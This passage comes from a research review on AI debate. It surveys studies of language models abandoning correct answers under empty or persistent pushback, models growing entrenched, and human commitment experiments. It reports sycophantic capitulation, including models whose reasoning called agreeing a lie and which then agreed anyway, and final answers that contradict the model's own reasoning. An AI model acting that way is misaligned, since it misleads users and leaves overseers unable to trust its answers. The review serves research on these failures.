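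Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, combines the two counts into one rule. If a model starts with accuracy a, abandons a share k of its right answers and repairs a share c of its wrong ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The challenge helps when the model's initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k). For Tran's model, that break-even point is 0.148/(0.148 + 0.597), or about 20%. At those rates, an empty challenge would improve the model's accuracy only on questions so hard that it initially got fewer than one in five right.

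### Whether an empty challenge can repair a wrong answer

Tran concludes that empty challenges turn right answers into wrong ones but don't repair errors. Tran thinks the 12 repairs in the table look like added randomness. Simply asking the model to answer again repaired none of the 81 errors, asking repeatedly up to the tenth turn repaired three, and starting a fresh chat repaired none.

The model did change its answers when the user named a different one. When the user stated the correct answer without giving a reason or calling the model wrong, the model corrected 57 of its 81 errors (70%). When the user stated a plausible wrong answer in the same way, the model abandoned 77 of its 119 right answers (65%). These rates are so close that the model seems to have adopted whatever answer it was given, mostly regardless of whether it was correct.

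Tran also gave four models a sentence retrieved from reference documents. Sentences containing the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors that remained after one request to answer again, while sentences without it corrected 2% to 12%. On questions the models had been getting right, sentences without the answer cut accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%. An opponent in a debate might therefore get a model to abandon a right answer by using an irrelevant quotation.

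Lee reaches a more favourable conclusion about empty challenges. Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and replied to each answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply of limited length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), before Lee read off its final choice.

| Model and test | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy, points |
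|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

With the longer limit, the models corrected many more of their wrong answers, while the number of right answers they abandoned changed much less. Guessing can't explain the corrections, because a model that dropped every wrong answer and picked one of the other three options at random would correct only a third of its errors. It would also have no basis for keeping its right answers.

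Reply length probably explains much of the disagreement about repair. Tran asked for short answers and never prompted the models to reason, and accepts that step-by-step reconsideration might do better. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, repair rates ranged from 3% to 22%, which includes Tran's 15%. The kind of question probably matters too. Thinking longer does little to help someone recall a forgotten fact, but it often helps with a multiple-choice question, where the right answer is among the options. Tran also tested school mathematics, where working through the problem helps, but still asked for short answers, and asking again repaired only 14 of 188 errors.

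Reply length doesn't explain the other half of the disagreement. Tran's model abandoned 60% of its correct answers, while Lee's abandoned between 4% and 20% whatever the limit on reply length. The two studies used different models, questions and wording, and neither study varied these factors one at a time.

Lee's results also don't show that the challenge caused the repairs. The models gave their first answer as a single letter, so the long reply was their first chance to reason. Lee didn't test models that reasoned at the same length without a challenge. Perhaps the reasoning produced all the repairs and the challenge only did harm. The two studies are compatible if models need new information or room to reason to repair an answer, and an objection alone provides neither.

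### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

Models that reason at length before answering usually give way less often to such pushback, but they vary a great deal. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine of them on multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model's first answer was right, it received eight further messages in random order, including "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim that most people disagree, and the bare suggestion of a wrong answer. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy, but it dropped its right answer at least once on 347 of 664 questions. GPT-OSS-120B did so on 30 of 621. In about half of its lapses, Claude went back to the right answer before the end. The researchers challenged only right answers, so their results can't show how often the same messages would have led a model to correct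 a wrong one.

In a second paper, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) compared the answers models gave under this kind of pressure with the reasoning they wrote before each answer. One question asked where in the throat tonsillar tissue is found. Qwen3-32B answered correctly, and the user asked "Are you sure?" In its reasoning, the model worked through the options again and settled on the right one, C, but it then answered D.

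Li and colleagues looked at the first time a model dropped each right answer and checked whether its reasoning still led to that answer. On two multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-32B's reasoning did so in about half of cases with thinking mode on, and in 13% and 15% of cases with it off. The researchers infer that a separate reasoning stage creates the gap between reasoning and answer.

The counts from one of the tests, MT-Consistency, support the weaker claim that thinking mainly prevented failures in which the reasoning also went wrong. With thinking off, the model abandoned 179 correct answers, and its reasoning was still correct in about 23 of those cases. With thinking on, it abandoned 67, and its reasoning was still correct in 34. Failures with incorrect reasoning therefore fell from about 156 to 33. Failures with correct reasoning rose by only about 11, but they made up a much larger share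 of the total.

A further test suggests that these failures arise late, as the model writes its reply. The researchers took the cases where the model reasoned correctly but answered wrongly, and measured the probability it gave each answer letter immediately after its reasoning. The correct letter was the most probable in 84% of these cases. The failures were concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a particular wrong letter.

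Rewriting answers to fix mismatches with the reasoning lowered accuracy. On MT-Consistency, 56% of the rewrites did harm and 13% corrected an error. Li and colleagues explain that reasoning written under pressure mentions both the right answer and the user's suggestion, and the rewritten answer often adopted the suggestion.

The evidence from other models is limited. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern, but in only 14 dropped answers on one test and 17 on the other. Still, the Qwen3 results show that a debater may concede without changing its reasoning.

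### Up to 25 turns of pressure

Most of these experiments stop after a few challenges. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a mistaken user who keeps pressing the point. In 100 conversations, the user believed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. In another 100, the user took a stereotype for granted. Each conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the model under test asserted the false belief as a general truth in its own voice, which Tang and colleagues call collapse.

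| Model | False belief: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

For each model, the false-belief figures include two to eight conversations in which the model never stated the truth to begin with. Leaving these out changes the figures little. A five-turn test would have missed more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses on false beliefs and all of its collapses on stereotypes.

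The simulated user had to bring a new argument every turn, chosen from a menu of 23 fallacies and one plain form of disagreement, so this isn't purely a test of capitulation. But the arguments don't seem to explain most of the weakening. The model's position weakened on 20% of turns that used a fallacy of logic and on 22% of those that used plain disagreement. The figure for emotional appeals was 44%, but the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to these appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

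Tang and colleagues also read the reasoning of the models that disclosed it. In 50% to 89% of collapses, depending on the model and the type of conversation, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left it out. In the tonsil example, by contrast, the reasoning settled on C and contained no plan to give any other answer.

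Like a flip rate, the benchmark would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its mind, because the user is always wrong. The adaptive simulated user was also unusually effective. It made DeepSeek collapse in 50% of conversations by turn 5, compared with 20% for a fixed script of four challenges.

### How the same model can harden and fold

Models sometimes give way when someone merely objects. This seems hard to reconcile with the debaters in the previous section, which grew more confident whatever their opponents said, but Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both tendencies in one model and separated them.

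Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told it what a second model had answered and how often that model was right, and asked for a final choice. The second model was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. Gemma could see its own first answer in half the trials. In the rest, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". People can't be tested this way because they remember what they said.

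The researchers compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence it should have had under Bayes' rule, given its initial confidence and the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser | First answer | Confidence compared with Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Hidden | About right |
| No answer | Visible | 21 points too high |
| Agrees | Hidden | 5 points too high |
| Agrees | Visible | 9 points too high |
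| Disagrees | Hidden | 30 points too low |
| Disagrees | Visible | 9 points too high |

So showing the model its own answer made it far more confident, though this gave it no new information. Disagreement lowered its confidence, but by too much. When its first answer was hidden, disagreement moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average, whereas agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far. When the answer was visible, the two errors partly offset each other, and the model ended up somewhat overconfident. After disagreement, it changed its answer in 85% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 39% when it was visible.

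Suppose the model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule gives

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should lose 17 points of confidence and keep its answer. If it loses 2.6 times that much, its confidence falls to about 36% and it switches answers.

The clearest case of capitulation involved an adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions. That is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement should have had no effect. Yet when the model's first answer was hidden, the model switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

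Kumaran and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the model's attachment to its visible answer. The model wasn't just copying, because when they displayed a wrong answer as its own in a task that involved picking the even number from a pair, it changed that answer in 75% of trials. It also wasn't favouring whatever answer it saw, because the attachment disappeared when they said that the visible answer had come from another model. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them, and GPT-4o overreacted to disagreement too. All these models are now old, and the main task was narrow.

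A debater can normally see its own earlier speeches, so this experiment offers one explanation for rising confidence in debates. It also suggests a drawback to Irving and colleagues' idea of giving each turn to a fresh agent. An agent that regards the earlier speeches as someone else's would probably be less attached to them, but nothing in these results suggests it would overreact less to opposition.

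The experiment doesn't support the idea that models become entrenched by overweighting evidence for their own position, since Gemma gave agreement almost the correct weight. Its tendency to keep a visible answer is also a different kind of entrenchment from the one the Martingale Score measures.

Studies of hardening and folding also measure confidence in different ways. Kumaran and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to each option, whereas Prasad and Nguyen asked debaters to state a bet. These two kinds of measure can disagree. When the user in Tran's trivia experiment asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell by 10 points on average, but the probability of the words in its answer rose by 14 in the same conversations. Stated confidence fell only in that model. However, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026)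 also found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later give its answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A debater's rising bet may therefore partly reflect commitment to its case rather than belief that the case is right.

### Sycophancy as a cause

The usual explanation for capitulation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Training is a plausible source, because people rate answers partly by whether they agree with them, and a model trained on those ratings learns that agreement scores well. In some conversations, a model reasoned that agreeing would be a lie and then agreed anyway, which is strong evidence that this happens. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resisted stereotypes better than false beliefs because safety training penalises endorsing a stereotype, while no comparable training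 teaches models to defend a fact against a persistent user.

Sycophancy doesn't fully explain capitulation. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the adviser was another model, so there was no user to flatter. A model may have learned more generally that an objection usually means it has made a mistake. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a sycophantic model should give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement, and Gemma hardly overweighted agreement. This is weaker evidence, because a sycophantic model has little to change when the other party already agrees.

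Uncertainty is another possible cause, since models more readily give up answers they gave with low confidence. But when Lee allowed full replies, Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11% of the correct answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

Li and colleagues attribute half of the failures in their nine-model study to "self-doubt" and "social conformity", but they define these causes largely by the message that preceded the failure. Five of the eight messages (63%) fall under these two headings, and those five account for 61% of the failures that the researchers tied to a type of message. The labels therefore reflect which messages the test used more than why the models failed.

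Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but this made no measurable difference. The model abandoned 7.9% of its right answers without the instruction and 7.3% with it. If models gave way only because they misunderstood what the user wanted, the instruction should have helped. However, the test used the 96-token limit, so it doesn't show whether the instruction would help a model with room to reason.

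### Giving way to other models

In debates that end in agreement, the pressure comes from other models, whose messages include arguments. A model that changes its answer may have done so because of those arguments or only because the other models gave a different answer.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three models from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, and let the models in each group read one another's answers and reasoning for two rounds. The researchers compared the accuracy of each group's majority vote before and after discussion. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten combinations of models, though the drop was often small enough to be due to chance. On school mathematics, it rose in six of the ten. A group of two Llamas and one Mistral did worse after discussion on all three tests, by 7 to 8 points, even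 though the stronger models had the majority.

Models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two models agreed. Wynn and colleagues take this as a sign of social influence, but a careful reasoner would also lose confidence if two competent colleagues disagreed. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of a failure, because it shows that the models weren't giving the right weight to what they read. Telling them they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't significantly reduce the number of right answers they abandoned.

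Discussion can also help, as it did for the two reasoning models in Vamosi and Forkert's study. The models that Wynn and colleagues tested were weaker and had no separate reasoning stage, which may explain some of the difference.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much discussion adds to a majority vote. Across seven tests, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% with a vote and no discussion, and 73.8% with the best discussion format. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The loss was largest on arithmetic, where a single Qwen copy working alone averaged 81% and a vote among the copies got 99%. After three rounds in which every copy read all the others' answers, the vote got 67%.

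To explain why discussion adds so little, Choi and colleagues model each participant as someone who keeps a tally of answers. Suppose a participant's tally holds S answers, a share p of them right. It gives its own answer by drawing at random in proportion to the tally. It then sees N answers from participants who are equally likely to be right, and adds them to the tally. On average, Np of the new answers are right, so the expected share of right answers is now

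(Sp + Np) / (S + N) = p

With a tally of three right answers and two wrong ones, p is 60%. Five more answers from similar participants add three right and two wrong on average, which brings the tally to six right out of ten, still 60%. Any one discussion may drift towards the truth or away from it, but the average across discussions stays the same.

Choi and colleagues call this a martingale. The property is a mark of sound updating in a single reasoner, as in the previous section, but in a group it means that discussion doesn't improve expected accuracy.

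The theorem assumes that participants count answers and ignore arguments, so it shows only that discussion can't make such participants more accurate on average. If participants could recognise a good argument, right answers would spread more easily than wrong ones and accuracy would rise. In the experiments, the individual models' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as it would if they were doing little more than counting answers.

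Choi and colleagues then changed the rules so that a model which had once given the right answer could never abandon it. After five rounds, average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, well above the 77% from voting alone. This gain probably overstates how much accuracy models lose by abandoning right answers, because the rule also preserves every lucky guess. The rule can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key. In a practical version, models kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This improved on ordinary discussion but averaged no more than 76%, slightly below voting without discussion.

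## Commitment and consistency in people, and how far the comparison holds

People also harden their positions and give way to pressure, and psychologists have run experiments on both behaviors since the 1950s. For AI debate, the causes matter as much as the similarity, because the remedy depends on the cause. If someone stands by an answer because others are watching, collecting answers in private should help. If they stand by it because they have just spent an hour gathering arguments for one side, privacy will do little, and studying the other side's case should help more. A language model could behave the same way for some other reason, in which case these remedies might not work.

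Some famous effects found in people have also turned out to be smaller, or failed to replicate, in larger studies, so a model that matches the textbook account of people may not match how people actually behave.

### Standing by an earlier choice

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, asked people to compare the lengths of lines after learning that others had given a wrong answer. Many went along with the group, but those who had first written down their own answer did so much less often. Writing it on a pad and then wiping the pad clean also helped, but less than writing on paper. Nobody else saw the pad, so the effect can't come only from having an audience. In this experiment, commitment protected correct answers. Similarly, in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma changed its answer in response to disagreement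 less often when it could see its own first answer.

Commitment can also make people comply. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. Fewer than one in five agreed when asked outright, compared with about three-quarters of those whom the researchers had earlier asked to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have since found that small first requests make people more likely to accept larger ones, but by much less on average than in this study. So the human evidence gives only modest support to the worry that a debater's first small concession will lead to a large one.

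Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had business students play an executive dividing $20 million between a company's two divisions, one of which had already received $10 million. Students who had chosen that division themselves and learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million of the new money, more than any other group. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) pooled the later research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* and confirmed that personal responsibility increases escalation, though it is one cause among several. If debaters worked the same way, those that chose their own answers would be more at risk of entrenchment than those assigned a side.

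Resisting an argument can also raise confidence. In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002), Tormala and Petty had students argue against a message in favour of new university exams. The students became more certain of their opposition when told the message was strong, but not when told the same message was weak. A position that survives a strong attack deserves more confidence, but these students were relying on a label. In later work with Clarkson, Tormala and Petty found that people who thought they had resisted badly became less certain. A debater that has just written a fluent rebuttal could make the same mistake as the students in the 2002 study, by treating having a reply as evidence that the reply was good.

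### Arguing for a view one does not hold

An assigned debater often has to argue for something it doesn't believe. Cognitive dissonance, the classic theory of how this affects people, holds that they feel discomfort when their actions contradict their beliefs and may change the beliefs to relieve it. In Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), people did a boring task and then told the next participant that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 to do this rated the task 1.8 points higher than people who hadn't been asked to lie, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. According to the theory, $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 wasn't, so people paid $1 relieved their discomfort by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad.

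Later experimenters varied choice instead of pay. They told some people to write an essay against their own opinion, and asked others to write one while stressing that they were free to refuse. The theory predicts that those who felt free will change their opinion more, because they can't blame the experimenter. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most were asked to write in favour of a policy they opposed, such as higher tuition fees.

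The instructions changed how much freedom people felt they had, but not their opinions. The two groups' average attitudes were 2.60 and 2.66, a standardised difference (Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores) of −0.03. The study being replicated, which had ten people in each group, had reported a d of 2.40. People who wrote against their own view did end up less opposed to the policy than people who wrote about something neutral, so arguing for a position shifted opinion whether or not people felt they had chosen to.

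Defenders of the theory reply that people in the "no choice" group still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using how free each participant reported feeling, and found that those who felt freer had moved further towards the position they argued in their essay. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), replying for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*, argue that people with strong opinions may feel less free when writing against them and also change their opinions less, which would produce the same correlation. They also list about a hundred earlier experiments, most of which had fewer than 25 people per condition. The large replication is better evidence about the effect of choice than those experiments, but it tested only one of the methods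 that support dissonance theory.

### Debaters who get their side by lot

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports the closest human parallel to assigned AI debate, a set of field experiments at four international debating competitions, two in person and two online. The organisers announced a motion, assigned sides at random and gave debaters 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers surveyed debaters just before the first speech and again after the hour-long debate, before anyone knew who had won. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions.

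In each survey, debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of Britons surveyed in 2018 thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the chance that teams on the proposition side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. This question excluded their own debate, so it measured confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The table gives the average gap between the two sides on each measure. If the assigned side had no effect, each gap should be close to zero.

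| Measure | Gap before debate | Gap after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the case (online tournaments) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Charity gift, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

Debaters had come to believe in their side before the debate began. None of the changes from before to after it was statistically significant, though the data can't rule out a modest change in either direction.

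A gap of 7 points between the sides means a shift of only a few points for each debater. In the online tournaments, adjudicators answering the same factual questions put the chance that facts favoured the proposition at 54.6% on average, compared with 60.5% for proposition debaters and 51.5% for opposition debaters. Across the three measures, the effect averaged about a fifth of what earlier laboratory experiments had found. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked especially divisive topics, and that journals may have favoured large effects.

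Offering a larger prize for accuracy made no clear difference. Debaters' chance of winning the prize was one minus the Brier score of their answer, where lower is better, and in the online tournaments the prize was either 5 or 50 euros. Debaters' average Brier score was about 0.34 with the small prize and 0.35 with the large one. The adjudicators, who had no side to argue, scored 0.31. All three groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The larger prize may have reduced bias in debaters' confidence, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

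More experienced debaters were less biased in their factual beliefs, with a gap of 4.1 points compared with 10.0 among less experienced debaters, but the two groups were about equally biased in their confidence. The adjudicators, who were experienced peers of the debaters, knew about the bias. They predicted a confidence gap of 7.7 points in the online tournaments, close to the actual 7.2.

### Why hearing the other side did not undo it

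The debaters learned more of the opposing case but did not move towards it. On average, they could list 2.8 arguments for the other side before the debate and 3.5 after it, and the share of their arguments that favoured their own side fell from 57% to 54.5%.

Before the debate, debaters had thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. To correct for it, debaters would have to recognize that they had found more arguments for their side because they were looking for them. The estimates depend on statistical assumptions, because the researchers didn't control how many arguments people found. An older experiment supports the same mechanism. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people negotiate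 a settlement in a fictitious lawsuit. Pairs who learned their sides only after reading the case file disagreed much less about what was fair than pairs who knew beforehand. A 2019 replication found an effect about half as large.

The debates did reduce disagreement along political lines. Before they began, debaters whose politics matched the motion were 4.6 points more likely than others to believe facts that supported it. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Many debaters were arguing against their own politics, so nobody was consistently defending these opinions during the hour. This suggests that listening to both sides changes people's minds, except about the position they are defending at the time.

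The debaters moved towards their randomly assigned side whether or not they had agreed with it, so this is not entrenchment as defined earlier. Prasad and Nguyen's models showed the same pattern when they raised bets that had started below 50%. However, people shifted during the preparation and hardly moved afterwards, whereas the models' bets kept rising during the debate. The measures also differed, since the models were betting on their own debate and could have been rating their own performance. Asking a model how often its side would win in debates between other models would make the comparison fairer.

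### Overconfidence that survives experience

*A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* (Meer and Van Wesep, 2007) compared American college debaters' predictions of success with their results. The debaters put their chances at 65% on average, and models that weren't told the odds started at 64% to 73%. With experience, the students' predictions became more accurate as they got better at telling likely wins from likely losses, but the predictions were still too high on average.

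Chess players also overestimate themselves. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 tournament players with an average of nearly 19 years' experience. They thought their true ability was 89 points above their official rating. By the standard rating formula, a player who really was underrated by that much would score about 63% against opponents with the same official rating. Evidently, feedback on results doesn't remove overconfidence by itself, even when it is precise and public.

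One explanation is that overconfidence helps people persuade others. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) told half their participants that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on a test. These participants became more confident about their scores, even in private. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same. Their participants also looked for information in a way that brought them more flattering feedback, and the resulting confidence made them more persuasive. At the debating competitions, speakers whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side got slightly higher marks, though this result was only marginally significant.

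A person who believes their own case may be more persuasive because their tone and nerves have no doubts to reveal. A model that debates in text has no nervous habits to hide. If judges reward confident prose, it could still learn to write confidently without raising its private estimate of how likely its case is to be right.

### When people argue badly but judge well

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly for arguing with one another. On their account, people look for arguments that support their own side and are easily satisfied with them, but are more demanding about other people's arguments. This works well in a group, because each member builds one case and the others test it. Their best-known evidence is a four-card logic puzzle that only about one person in ten solves alone but most small groups solve after discussion.

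Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested this account directly in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers, and were later shown one of their own answers and explanations as if it came from someone else. Of those who didn't recognise it as their own, more than half rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when it was wrong. So people can find flaws in an argument that they missed when they made it. The evidence is strongest for problems whose answer is easy to recognise once someone explains it, and gives less reason to expect the same when people argue over a policy motion.

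The theory suits AI debate well because it predicts that advocates will be one-sided and depends on the audience being fair. It is also consistent with the debating competitions, where participants had to produce arguments and then weigh them while still invested in one side.

Having to justify an opinion can make people either more self-critical or more defensive. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability*, found that people who knew their audience's opinion moved towards it, while those who didn't know it thought about the issue in a more balanced way and anticipated objections. But if people had already stated a position before learning that they would have to justify it, they spent their effort defending it. A later review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability encourages self-criticism mainly when people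 expect it before forming an opinion and don't know what the audience thinks. An assigned debater has a position from the start, so these findings suggest it would defend that position. Moving towards a known audience's opinion resembles capitulation in models, which was also more common when the user named a particular answer.

Even someone arguing alone against a skilled persuader may not become more entrenched. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue against people's opinions and asked for their belief after every message. Of the 84 people whose beliefs the researchers tracked, 44 barely changed their views. The other 40 moved substantially towards GPT-5's position early on, then moved partway back. Neither group became more extreme on average.

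Moore and colleagues then prompted language models to play the person in these conversations. A separate model rated how human the exchanges looked, giving those with real people 80 out of 100 and those with simulated people about 65. A naive persuader also swayed the simulated people too easily. Prompting alone doesn't make models update their views the way people do, even though they were trained on a great deal of writing about how people argue.

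### Two classic experiments repeated on models

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave GPT-4o a version of the dissonance experiment. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about the normal distribution in statistics, and then rated Putin as a leader. The prompt told it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge. In half the runs, the researchers told the model which essay to write. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but added that they already had plenty of one kind and needed the other.

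Compared with the essay on statistics, a favourable essay raised the rating by 0.95 standard deviations without a choice and by 1.24 with one. A hostile essay lowered it by 0.81 without a choice and by 1.09 with one. Differences in essay quality, as rated by a separate model, did not explain the extra effect of choice. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had some functional counterpart of a human self, though they say this does not imply consciousness and may be a kind of mimicry.

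Vaidis and colleagues failed to find the effect of choice in thousands of people, so GPT-4o matched dissonance theory better than people did. Perhaps the model learned how people are supposed to behave from decades of writing about dissonance, or from stories in which characters come to believe what they freely say.

Two other details fit poorly with dissonance. Discomfort should arise only when an essay contradicts the writer's opinion, but the favourable and hostile essays had similar effects, and they can't both have strongly contradicted what the model would otherwise have said. Lehr and colleagues also describe the effects as far larger than those in people. But Cohen's d divides the shift in opinion by the spread of scores, which is usually smaller across repeated runs of one model than across different people, so the same shift produces a larger d.

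Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated Staw's investment experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini and got the opposite of the human result. When the first investment had gone badly, the model gave the failing division $4.65 million of the next $20 million if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, it gave the division about $14 million in both cases. The amount depended mainly on the division's results, and responsibility for a failing investment slightly reduced it.

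When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals for three rounds, they escalated in 99.2% of runs. When one copy made the decision and the other only advised, the rate was 46.2%. The discussion between equals resembles the consensus-seeking debates described earlier, in which models echoed each other.

In the other version, the prompt cast o4-mini as a finance executive who had championed a division for over twenty years. The executive's stock options depended on the division, which was in decline, and a divorce and a child's tuition fees added to the pressure. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. The model had made no earlier decision, and the stock options gave the executive a financial reason to favour the division, so the result is better evidence that a model will act out the character in its prompt than that it becomes committed to its own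 choices.

### What could take the place of a reputation

Explanations of why people stick to commitments usually appeal to how they look to others or to themselves. Concern for an audience seems to explain little of why models grow more confident, because bets in Prasad and Nguyen's debates rose about as much in private as when opponents could see them.

A simpler explanation is that a language model continues the text it is given, and text is usually consistent with itself. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain why GPT-4o's ratings changed even when it had no choice. They argue that it can't explain the effect of choice, because a favourable essay is just as favourable whoever decided on it. But this rules out only a carry-over of positive or negative tone from the essay. The model is also continuing the prompt, which includes whether it had a choice. A writer who volunteers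 to praise Putin probably likes him more than one who does so under orders, and a model that has learned to continue text plausibly would rate him accordingly. The experiment therefore can't show whether the effect of choice comes from text continuation or from a self.

Other results limit how much consistent text can explain. O4-mini could see its earlier investment and still moved its money, so a model doesn't always stay consistent when clear new figures point the other way. The GPT-4o experiment, by contrast, supplied no new facts about Putin between the essay and the rating. This difference fits Akke and colleagues' suggestion that models entrench when they reason without new data.

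Gemma's attachment to a visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model, much as people became critical of their own arguments when they thought a stranger had made them. This difference in how Gemma treats its own answers may be the closest thing to self-image in these experiments, but it depends on a label in the text. Gemma showed no lingering commitment once its first answer was no longer visible, whereas the debaters in the competitions still had about 80% of their bias in factual beliefs the following day.

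The imbalance of arguments may be enough to explain confidence escalation. A debater bets before it has seen its opponent's latest speech, and if it fails to allow for that, it makes the same mistake that Schwardmann and colleagues found in people. It could make this mistake without having a self or a reputation. A model trained to win debates might also become overconfident for other reasons, but the models in these experiments had not been trained on the debates themselves.

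One experiment could separate these explanations. After a debate, researchers would show the transcript to fresh copies of the debater, telling some that they had written one side's speeches and others that two strangers had written everything. They would then ask each copy who is likely to win. If both groups favour the same side, the arguments explain the preference, but if only the first group favours the side it was told it wrote, the claim of authorship explains it. Researchers could also balance the number of speeches each copy reads to see whether the imbalance matters. Only the first part of this design has a human equivalent, and it works only on people who fail to recognise their own arguments.

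## The judge: whether verdicts follow the arguments

Entrenchment and capitulation do more damage in a judge than in a debater, because the judge's verdict decides the debate and, in training, determines the debaters' reward. A judge can still weigh the case an entrenched debater makes. But if the judge is entrenched, the debaters get the same reward whatever they say, and if it capitulates, it rewards whichever debater pressed it last.

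Suppose the winner of an assigned debate receives +1 and the loser −1. If the judge picks the right answer with probability p, the debater defending that answer receives on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If the judge is right 60% of the time, the debater defending the true answer receives an average reward of 0.2 per debate. At 50% accuracy the average is zero, and at 40% the reward favours the debater defending the false answer. A useful debate has to raise the judge's accuracy, and measuring the increase requires knowing what the judge thought before the debate.

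### People who answered before the debate

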